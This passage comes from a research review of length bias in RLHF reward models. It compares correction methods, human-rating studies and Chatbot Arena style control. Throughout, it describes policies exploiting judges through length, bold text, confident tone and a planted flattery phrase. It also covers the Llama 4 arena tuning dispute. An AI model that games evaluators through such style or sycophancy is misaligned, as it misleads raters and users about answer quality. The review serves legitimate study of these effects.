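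They used each corrected reward model to relabel 8,000 comparisons and trained policies on them with DPO. GPT-4 compared these policies with the starting model on AlpacaEval:

| Policy and correction | Answer length (tokens) | Plain win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 254 | 61.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 227 | 62.9 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 244 | 63.2 | 58.9 |
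| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 174 | 67.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 267 | 59.8 | 57.4 |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 250 | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 214 | 61.2 | 58.0 |
| Gemma2-9B, bias fitting | 189 | 61.6 | 59.5 |

The plain win rate is more persuasive than the adjusted win rate, which can still vary with length. A judge that favours long answers should have lowered the plain rate when answers became 30% shorter, but the rate rose by 5.6 points for Qwen and 1.8 for Gemma. Best-of-8 selection also gave both models a higher win rate with fewer tokens.

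ODIN helped much less in these tests than in the original study. With DPO, it added only 0.3 and 0.6 points to the length-controlled win rate, and it hardly shortened Qwen's answers.

Zhao and colleagues also report higher scores with bias fitting on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge model scores out of ten. Scores rose from 4.44 to 4.82 for Qwen and from 3.53 to 3.99 for Gemma. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, both models gained 1.6 points, or around nine answers out of about 540. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals.

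Another approach is to edit the training data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) rewrite answers so that either the length or the content changes while the other stays roughly fixed. To test for length bias, they change the length of the answer the reward model prefers, keep its meaning, and check whether the preference reverses. If it reverses in more than half of such tests, they add the edited pair to the training data with the other answer as the winner. They also add pairs of equal length in which one answer has worse content. They report less length bias in the rewards and more concise answers from the policy.

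The edits can change an answer's format as well as cut filler, so a reward model could learn from these pairs to favour or avoid a format. Shortening an answer may also remove a useful caveat, in which case the original preference was sound and the new label is wrong. The researchers use a classifier to filter out edits that change the meaning, so the result depends on how well it detects such losses.

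Robust reward model training, by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, also augments the preference data, but Kim and colleagues criticise it for controlling the pairs only loosely. Singhal and colleagues had tried a simpler version that trained the reward model to prefer any answer to the right prompt over an answer to another prompt. Their policies won 49%, 58% and 44% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy on the three datasets. As with balancing, only the technical questions showed a gain, but this time the answers were no shorter (256 tokens).

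### Capability scores after length control

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called DIR. During reward model training, a small classifier learns to predict from the reward model's activations which of two answers is longer. The reward model learns to make this classifier fail while still predicting the raters' choices. This can remove relationships with length that a simple correlation misses.

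The correction was mild. On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. The researchers then trained policies with PPO on 20,000 prompts, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from a less thoroughly trained Llama-3 model. They compared the results with several other corrections, including a penalty of 0.001 points per token. The table gives accuracy in percent on six of their nine benchmarks, and the average over all nine:

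| Benchmark | Llama-3.1, baseline | Llama-3.1, length penalty | Llama-3.1, DIR | Llama-3, baseline | Llama-3, length penalty | Llama-3, DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 83.9 | 76.0 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.8 | 65.5 | 78.0 | 44.9 | 46.2 | 52.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 72.3 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 70.1 | 60.4 | 70.1 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 63.4 |
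| RACE (reading) | 66.5 | 78.9 | 62.0 | 79.2 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 32.6 | 47.2 | 55.9 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 52.5 |
| Average of nine | 62.8 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 59.3 |

The same length penalty lowered the Llama-3.1 policy's scores by 8 points on mathematics and 10 on coding but barely lowered the Llama-3 policy's. This difference is consistent with the theory of Lamparth and colleagues. Trivia accuracy rose by 15 points with one starting model and didn't change with the other, whereas it had collapsed in their GRPO run.

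DIR had the highest average score with both starting models, but without TriviaQA its average gain with Llama-3.1 shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.9. The baseline's TriviaQA score was unusually low, and a policy trained on a public Skywork reward model scored 49.0 without any length control. Length control therefore can't be the main cause of the improvement on TriviaQA.

The IFEval gains of 5 and 7 points are more convincing because a program checks the answers, so bold text can't bias the scoring. However, some IFEval instructions limit length, so a policy that stops padding might do better on those without improving in other ways.

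A Qwen3 judge preferred the Llama-3.1 policy trained with DIR to the baseline in 54.3% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. The DIR policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, against 754 for the baseline. Li and colleagues also added DIR to DPO, and the resulting policies had win rates against the base model of 49.1% with Llama-3.1 and 45.3% with Llama-3. These were higher than the rates for ordinary DPO (44.1% and 38.6%) and DPO with a length term (46.6% and 41.0%), but all were below 50%, so the judge preferred the base model to every DPO policy. With Llama-3, the paper reports an average gain of 6.8 points from adding DIR to DPO, but its nine benchmark scores give an average gain of only 3.1.

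Li and colleagues have some direct evidence on whether corrections interfere with each other. They put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of some training answers so that it often marked the preferred one. Then they tested whether reward models could still pick the better answer when the worse one began with the phrase. With the phrase in 40% of the training answers, accuracy was:

- 82.6% with no correction;
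- 88.6% with a correction for the phrase alone;
- 84.4% with corrections for both the phrase and length.

Adding the length correction therefore undid about two thirds of the protection against flattery. When the phrase was in 80% of the training answers, the loss was much smaller, from 86.2% to 85.1%. In both settings, correcting for the phrase as well as length left a slightly stronger correlation with length than correcting for length alone. Both corrections still did better than no correction. Testing a reward model corrected only for length would show whether length control by itself makes flattery more effective, but that test is missing.

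### Where ODIN and balancing did worse

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, re-implemented ODIN and data balancing and compared the trained policies with an uncorrected one. They used the question-answering data from Singhal and colleagues' study and started from Vicuna-7B, as Chen and colleagues had. GPT-4o was the judge:

| Policy | Answer length (tokens) | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
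|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 198 | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28 | 41 | 31 |
| Prompt-dependent correction | 228 | 37 | 35 | 28 |

The uncorrected policy's answers averaged 261 tokens. Balancing halved that length, but the resulting policy clearly lost to the uncorrected one. The ODIN policy's answers were about a fifth shorter than the uncorrected policy's, and the two roughly tied.

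The last row is the group's own method. Like ODIN, it splits the reward into a quality score and a length score, but it doesn't discard the length score. Another part of the network reads the prompt and decides how much weight length should have:

reward = quality score + (weight for this prompt) × length score

The argument is that a correction that treats all prompts alike will shorten some answers too much, because some prompts call for long answers. A person who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants some detail, while a person who asks why garlic tastes hot may want one sentence. Bu and colleagues found some support for this in Reddit data. Length was linked more strongly to human ratings in some forums than in others, and their reward model followed this variation more closely than ODIN's did.

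ODIN's results also varied by type of prompt. It won 30% and lost 22% on "length-neutral" prompts, but won 26% and lost 40% on "length-sensitive" ones. The overall draw depends on the mix of prompts, because it averages two groups of equal size. With these figures, ODIN would win more often than it lost if fewer than about 36% of prompts were length-sensitive.

The two labels don't describe the prompts very well, though. Bu and colleagues call a prompt length-sensitive if the rater preferred the longer of its two answers in the dataset. A different pair of answers could have put the same prompt in the other group, and the rater might have preferred the longer answer for reasons unrelated to its length.

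The sample also seems to be small. All the shares the group reports for each type of prompt are even percentages, which suggests 50 prompts of each type and 100 in total. If so, two equally good policies would produce a gap as large as balancing's 25 wins against 45 losses about 2% of the time, and a gap as large as the prompt-dependent correction's 37 wins against 28 losses about 30% of the time. The evidence that balancing hurt on these data is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the correction helped. In tests by Li and colleagues, the correction raised the average over nine benchmarks by 1.1 and 2.0 points, which is also a modest gain.

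### Why the ODIN results differ

Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal length, while Bu and colleagues compared a 206-token policy with a 261-token one. Both findings can be true, because an ODIN policy can beat an ordinary policy of the same length and only tie with a longer one. Whether a tie with 21% fewer tokens counts as a success depends on whether GPT-4o favours longer answers and whether the extra 55 tokens helped the reader.

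Tuning also differed. Chen and colleagues searched many settings and reported the best policies at each length. Bu and colleagues compared one policy per method, all from the same training step and with the same KL setting. This can put a method at a disadvantage if it needs a different KL penalty or more steps.

The preference data probably matter most. In the original study, ODIN's correction lowered the reward model's accuracy by about one point on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy did not fall. On the question-answering data that Bu and colleagues used, it fell from 62.2% to 57.9%, and Singhal and colleagues' balanced reward model fell almost to chance on the same data. If a reward model learns little besides length from a dataset, then removing length leaves the policy with little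 to learn, whatever the method. The gain from balancing on technical questions also fits this explanation, since that reward model kept an accuracy of 62% with no positive correlation with length.

### The results together

The table covers the results with both a length and a comparison:

| Study and correction | Policy | Answer length, uncorrected → corrected (tokens) | Judge | Result | Off-target features measured in the policy |
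|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, balanced data, technical questions | Llama-7B, PPO | 257 → 148 | Simulated raters | 57% wins against uncorrected | None |
| Singhal and colleagues, balanced data, dialogue | Llama-7B, PPO | 94 → 82 | Simulated raters | 44% wins against uncorrected | None |
| Chen and colleagues, ODIN | Vicuna-7B, PPO and ReMax | Matched | GPT-4, eight students | Higher score at equal length | None |
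| Bu and colleagues, balanced data | Vicuna-7B, PPO | 261 → 125 | GPT-4o | 25% wins, 45% losses against uncorrected | None |
| Bu and colleagues, ODIN | Vicuna-7B, PPO | 261 → 206 | GPT-4o | 28% wins, 31% losses against uncorrected | None |
| Bu and colleagues, prompt-dependent | Vicuna-7B, PPO | 261 → 228 | GPT-4o | 37% wins, 28% losses against uncorrected | None |
| Zhao and colleagues, bias fitting | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 254 → 174 | GPT-4 | Length-controlled win rate 58.6% → 62.2% | None |
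| Zhao and colleagues, bias fitting | Gemma2-9B, DPO | 267 → 189 | GPT-4 | Length-controlled win rate 57.4% → 59.5% | None |
| Li and colleagues, DIR | Llama-3.1-8B, PPO | 754 → 679 | Qwen3-235B | 54.3% wins against baseline | None |

### Is the survey's standard fair?

The last column reflects the main criticism in the survey by Lamparth and colleagues, that none of the 30 works measures the trained policy thoroughly enough to confirm that a correction removed a bias.

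The survey also counts five works in which quality fell. This is not a failure rate, because a work counts if quality fell in even one setting. Three are studies by Singhal et al., Park et al. and Bu et al., and the other two are corrections that Lamparth et al. re-tested. One of the re-tested corrections still improved results with four of five reward models. Bu et al.'s own method gained overall, so the fall in their study presumably comes from their versions of ODIN and balancing.

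Requiring zero change in other features is also too strict, because almost any length correction that works removes some list items or repeated sentences.

Still, the missing measurements could change the conclusions. The largest gain in plain win rate above was the 5.6 points that bias fitting added for Qwen. If GPT-4 Turbo's roughly 90% preference for the bold version of an answer held here, adding bold text to an evenly matched answer would raise its chance of winning by about 40 points. The policy could then have gained all 5.6 points by adding bold text to one answer in seven, without improving the content. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published results don't rule it out.

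Some of this evidence would be easy to collect, because the researchers already had the models' answers and a program can count list items and bold text in seconds. Measuring confidence and sycophancy requires extra questions with known answers, as in the GRPO experiment, so it is less reasonable to fault a paper for omitting those measurements.

A fairer minimum would be to compare the length-controlled policy with an uncorrected policy of about the same length, and to count the formats that judges are known to favour. ODIN's design already provides the matched policies. Counting the bold text and lists in the answers of two policies that both average 230 tokens would show whether the ODIN policy won by formatting more heavily.

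## Human ratings and public votes

Automatic judges produced most of the win rates above. Human ratings are a more direct test because people are the intended readers, but raters can also favour length, formatting or a confident tone. Few studies have asked people to compare a length-corrected policy with an uncorrected one. Most of the human evidence instead shows which features people reward, and therefore which ones a policy could still exploit.

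### How much of the preference for summaries was due to length

Researchers at OpenAI adjusted human ratings for length years before the length-controlled win rate existed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used PPO to train policies to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Paid labellers chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers trained reward models on about 65,000 of these choices.

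Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries within the limit, and the policies learned to write them. The researchers estimated the effect of length with the same kind of regression later used for the length-controlled win rate, using the ratio of the two summaries' lengths as the length term. Controlling for length lowered the preference for the largest policy's summaries over those written by Reddit users by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of that policy's advantage over a supervised model of the same size trained only on example summaries.

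Most of the preference therefore remained after the adjustment, unlike the reward gain on Singhal and colleagues' question-answering data. The token limit probably helped, since it left the policy little room to pad. The researchers also supervised the labellers closely, and agreed with them on 73% of comparisons in the main evaluation.

The group checked one off-target feature, copying, by measuring the share of a summary's word pairs that also appear, in the same order, in the post. This share was 46% for the larger policy and 53% for the smaller one, compared with 49% for the supervised model. Copying didn't consistently replace length, although these policies had only a length limit and no correction to the reward.

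A smaller test compares the reward model's taste for length with that of the labellers. Some labellers edited summaries to improve them, and others then compared the edited and original versions without knowing which was which:

| Effect of the edit on length | People preferred the edit (%) | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2 | 66.0 |
| Longer | 88.6 | 89.2 |

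The reward model matched people on improvements that added text, but it scored 10 points lower than people on improvements that cut text. The averages in the paper imply that about three quarters of the edits made the summary longer, so people also saw more room to add than to cut. But the reward model exaggerated the difference, and a policy trained on it would learn less about cutting than it could have learned from the labellers.

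Length mattered more on news articles. Labellers rated the first three sentences of an article 6.23 out of 7 as a summary, and the dataset's reference summary, which was about a third shorter, 5.54. The researchers estimated that the three sentences would have scored 5.68 at equal length, so length accounted for about four fifths of the gap.

Raters can also adjust for length themselves. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes asking labellers to treat each summary's length as its budget and choose the summary that used its budget better. A 100-token summary could then beat a 200-token one that contained more. Length had no significant effect on the ratings under this instruction. This method controls for length before reward model training, but raters must be able to judge how much a summary of a given length could have contained.

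### The human test of a length-corrected policy

Shen and colleagues ran the main direct test. Their small second model received inputs with random noise added, which disrupts the meaning and leaves it to learn simple patterns such as length. The main reward model could then concentrate on the rest of the raters' preferences. For the human evaluation, they trained a policy from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with PPO, and compared its answers with three alternatives. A tie counts as half a win:

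| Opponent of the length-corrected policy | People (%) | AlpacaFarm's automatic judges (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the uncorrected reward | 57.47 | 61.43 | 59.56 |
| Starting model | 54.23 | 59.42 | 56.42 |
| Preferred answer in the training data | 67.69 | 74.42 | 75.32 |

On the same dataset, the corrected policy's answers averaged 586 units, against 689 for the uncorrected policy and 513 for the starting model. The unit is probably characters, because the researchers capped answers at 512 tokens. People preferred the corrected policy's answers even though they were 15% shorter, so a taste for length can't explain this result. The correction didn't stop growth in length entirely, since the answers were still 14% longer than the starting model's.

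The first two rows suggest that ordinary PPO didn't improve on the starting model. The corrected policy beat the uncorrected one by more than it beat the starting model, so raters would probably have slightly preferred the starting model to the uncorrected policy. However, these differences may be noise. Shen and colleagues don't report how many raters or comparisons they used, only that they selected a limited number of samples. Assuming no ties, 57.47% would differ reliably from an even split only with at least about 170 comparisons, and 54.23% only with at least about 540.

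The raters could answer only win, lose or tie. The paper doesn't mention asking them why they preferred an answer, or whether it was accurate or complete, sounded too certain, or refused a reasonable request. A vote for a shorter answer counts the same whether the answer had become more useful or more confident.

A single vote can reflect several differences between answers, as two examples in the paper show. When a user asked which stretches to do after waking up, the uncorrected policy described three at length. The corrected policy listed five in a slightly shorter answer, explained each one less, and added advice to consult a professional. In response to a violent prompt, the uncorrected policy wrote the user's side of the conversation as well as its own, while the corrected policy only objected. Raters who saw many failures like this would favour the corrected policy whatever they thought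 about length. These examples were selected by the researchers, so they don't show how often either pattern occurred.

The group also trained a policy on the small length-focused model alone but reports no human ratings of it. On one of the two prompt sets, this policy scored higher than the corrected policy on four of five reward models, including two corrected ones. High reward was therefore not good evidence of quality in this experiment, so the evidence of quality comes mainly from the human comparison.

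Other human tests of corrected policies are small too. The student ratings of ODIN's answers are better controlled for length but cover few prompts. Automatic judges produced the win rates for the newer corrections by Bu, Li, Zhao and their colleagues. Most of the human evidence for length-corrected policies comes from two small studies from 2023 and 2024, and neither reports how much of any off-target feature the rated answers contained.

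### How dense readers want a text to be

If training stops rewarding length, a policy can try to fit more into the same number of words. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Dense*, tested how dense readers want summaries to be. GPT-4 summarised 100 news articles five times each. Each version after the first had to add one to three missing entities, such as people, places or dates, without getting longer. Four of the paper's authors then picked the best of the five versions for each article. Random choices would give each version 20% of the votes.

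| Step | Tokens | Entities per token | First-place votes (%) | GPT-4's overall rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 0.089 | 8.3 | 4.41 |
| 2 | 67 | 0.129 | 30.8 | 4.58 |
| 3 | 67 | 0.148 | 23.0 | 4.57 |
| 4 | 69 | 0.158 | 22.5 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 72 | 0.167 | 15.5 | 4.58 |

The prompt for the first version instructed GPT-4 to use filler phrases to reach the target length. That version's 8% share of the votes is some evidence that people dislike padding even when every alternative is about as long. The remaining votes were spread across the later steps. Step 2 won most often, and the median choice was step 3, which is almost as dense as the human-written summaries (0.151). GPT-4's ordinary summaries, prompted simply to be brief, had a density of 0.122, so readers wanted somewhat more information than the model supplied by default.

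The densest version lost votes because it was harder to read. In one case the raters rejected, GPT-4 had squeezed two facts about a cyberattack into an awkward phrase to make room for details about the television network's audience. GPT-4's coherence ratings fell at every step, from 4.96 to 4.61, but its overall rating peaked at step 4. A policy trained on such a judge might pack in slightly more detail than people want, though the overall ratings differ by only a few hundredths after the first step.

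The four raters agreed very little (Fleiss' kappa was 0.112, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One preferred step 4 most often, while another gave 43% of their first-place votes to step 2. The raters had also designed the method, and the study covers only short news summaries. It supports the broad conclusion that both padding and overpacking lose votes, but not a precise target.

### Confident answers and the errors raters miss

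Tone is a harder problem than density, because it can affect raters' ability to notice mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the authors themselves checked a subset of 300 answers more carefully. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals:

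| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Repetition, crowdworkers | Repetition, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 1.2 | 10.5 |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the authors. They found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. They also reported less repetition in those answers, so a confident tone may make both padding and mistakes harder to notice.

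The authors' figures come from only about 60 answers per style, so the gap between 24.6% and 20.3% amounts to about two answers and doesn't show that an assertive instruction makes models less accurate. The evidence that crowdworkers overlooked errors is much stronger, because they reported errors in assertive answers about a tenth as often as the authors did. However, the authors designed the experiment and acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

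The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, and the researchers suggest that they had fewer errors because they made fewer claims. Shortening an answer could therefore make it more accurate, while a cautious tone makes it look less accurate to raters. Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, though the researchers note that better answers may sound more assertive. Quality also rose with length until repetition became a problem, which fits the finding that people penalise padding.

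This limits what human ratings can show about bias substitution. If ordinary raters judge true quality in Lamparth and colleagues' classification, a policy that has become more confident and less accurate can look like a success. In the group's GRPO run, the researchers used reference answers to detect a fall in trivia accuracy, but raters judging overall quality might have missed it.

Raters are much better at noticing refusals. In a separate experiment on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A policy that responded to length control by refusing more would probably lose human comparisons, so exploitation through refusals is less likely when the reward reflects human ratings than when it comes from a model that favours caution.

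The questions raters receive also affect their scores. Overall scores followed specific errors more closely among raters who had checked for those errors than among raters who gave only an overall score. A study that asks about accuracy and caveats before asking for a preference might therefore reach a different result from one that asks only which answer is better.

The four studies that describe their human ratings in this much detail differ mainly in what they asked for and how they handled length:

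| Study | Raters | Material | Instructions | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hired labellers, trained by the researchers | About 65,000 comparisons for training, plus separate evaluations | Six qualities, with conciseness fifth in rough order of importance | Limited to 48 tokens, then adjusted by regression |
| Shen and colleagues | Number not reported | Number of comparisons not reported | Win, lose or tie | Not fixed |
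| Adams and colleagues | Four of the authors | Five summaries for each of 100 articles | The definition of a good summary from Stiennon and colleagues | Nearly fixed |
| Hosking and colleagues, tone experiment | Native English speakers recruited online | 1,500 answers, 7,200 annotations | Separate groups for overall quality, for errors and for tone | Not fixed |

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

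Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and vote without instructions on how to weigh length or formatting. Their votes give researchers far more human judgements than any laboratory study. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the team behind the site, estimates how much style affects these votes.

The ordinary ranking fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one strength per language model in place of a reward score. The team added four terms, for differences in answer length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. They measured each difference relative to the total:

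(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens thus differ by only 0.02, whereas answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The team then normalised these values so that the weights would be comparable:

| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
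| Length only | 0.267 | not included | not included | not included |

If one unit is a standard deviation, which the post doesn't state, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong opponent's would win about 56% of votes, and an answer one unit higher on all three formatting features would win about 52%. If the model left out length, the formatting figure would be about 55%, so roughly two thirds of the apparent effect of formatting came from formatted answers also being longer.

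These weights are much smaller than the formatting preferences of some automatic judges. But even small effects changed the ranking, because many models were close together. The table gives overall ranks, with ties:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
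| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for length alone did not remove the effect of formatting on several models' rankings. GPT-4o-mini lost two places when the team adjusted for length and five when it adjusted for both length and formatting, while Claude 3 Opus gained two places and then six. On a subset of harder prompts, adjusting for both moved GPT-4o-mini from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th.

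LMSYS released the data and announced that it would extend style control to all leaderboard categories. Arena, the organisation that now runs the site, later added emoji counts and tone to the controls. A Gemini model sorted answers into five tone classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the advantage of a positive tone remained when the regression left out formatting. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. The tone classes measure warmth and enthusiasm, so they don't show whether voters reward expressed certainty.

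### The Llama 4 arena version

The experimental Llama 4 model had already caused a dispute. In April 2025 it ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* gives its score as 1417 and explains that Meta had optimised it for conversation. Meta released a different version to the public.

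The site's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. They wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the published answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The public version ranked 32nd when the operators added it.

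Meta tuned the arena version for human preference and got several stylistic features at once. A correction for length would have left the formatting, emojis and enthusiastic tone. This isn't a case of substitution, because Meta hadn't applied length control to the arena version. The drop of 30 places also doesn't measure the value of style, since the two versions may have differed in content too.

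Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticise the leaderboard on other grounds, arguing in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that its rankings are open to distortion. Arena replied that one performance gain they cited came from a static benchmark with 500 data points and a language model as judge. Such gains don't necessarily carry over to human votes.

### Why these weights don't show what style causes

The style weights show which features are associated with winning votes. They would measure the effect of style only if answers that differ in length or formatting were otherwise equally good, and on the site they often aren't.

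For example, suppose voters dislike refusals but don't care about length. In 200 of 1,000 votes, a short refusal faces a full answer, and the full answer wins 90% of the time. In the other 800 votes, both models answer, and the longer answer wins half the time. The longer answer then wins 58% of all votes, and the regression would give length a positive weight. The terms for each model don't correct this, because the same model refuses some prompts and answers others.

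This may have happened to some extent. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes GPT-4o-mini's success over Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly to its lists and line breaks and partly to Claude refusing slightly too many requests. LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as a possible extra feature but left them out of the published regression.

Length can also be a sign of quality. The LMSYS team gives the example of a reasoning question on which one model explains its steps, which makes the answer longer and may make it better. Setting the length term to zero then removes credit for the explanation, so a model could fall in the ranking because it works through problems carefully. A fall under style control therefore doesn't prove that a model was exploiting voters.

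Liu (2026) applied logistic regression to 140,000 Arena votes to study why models win, but a larger sample only estimates the same association more precisely. The earlier human results on formatting don't settle the question either, because the answers in *From Lists to Emojis* also differed in content and Soumik's raters judged only 30 pairs.

A randomised trial would avoid the problem. The site could take one answer, make versions with and without bold text or padding, and show each voter one at random. Any difference in win rates would come from the edit. In 2024 the LMSYS team wrote that it wanted to run such trials. To test length control itself, researchers would also need to show voters answers of similar length from two policies trained identically except for the length correction, and ask separately about accuracy, useful detail and confidence. Because raters miss errors in confident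 answers, someone would still have to check the facts.
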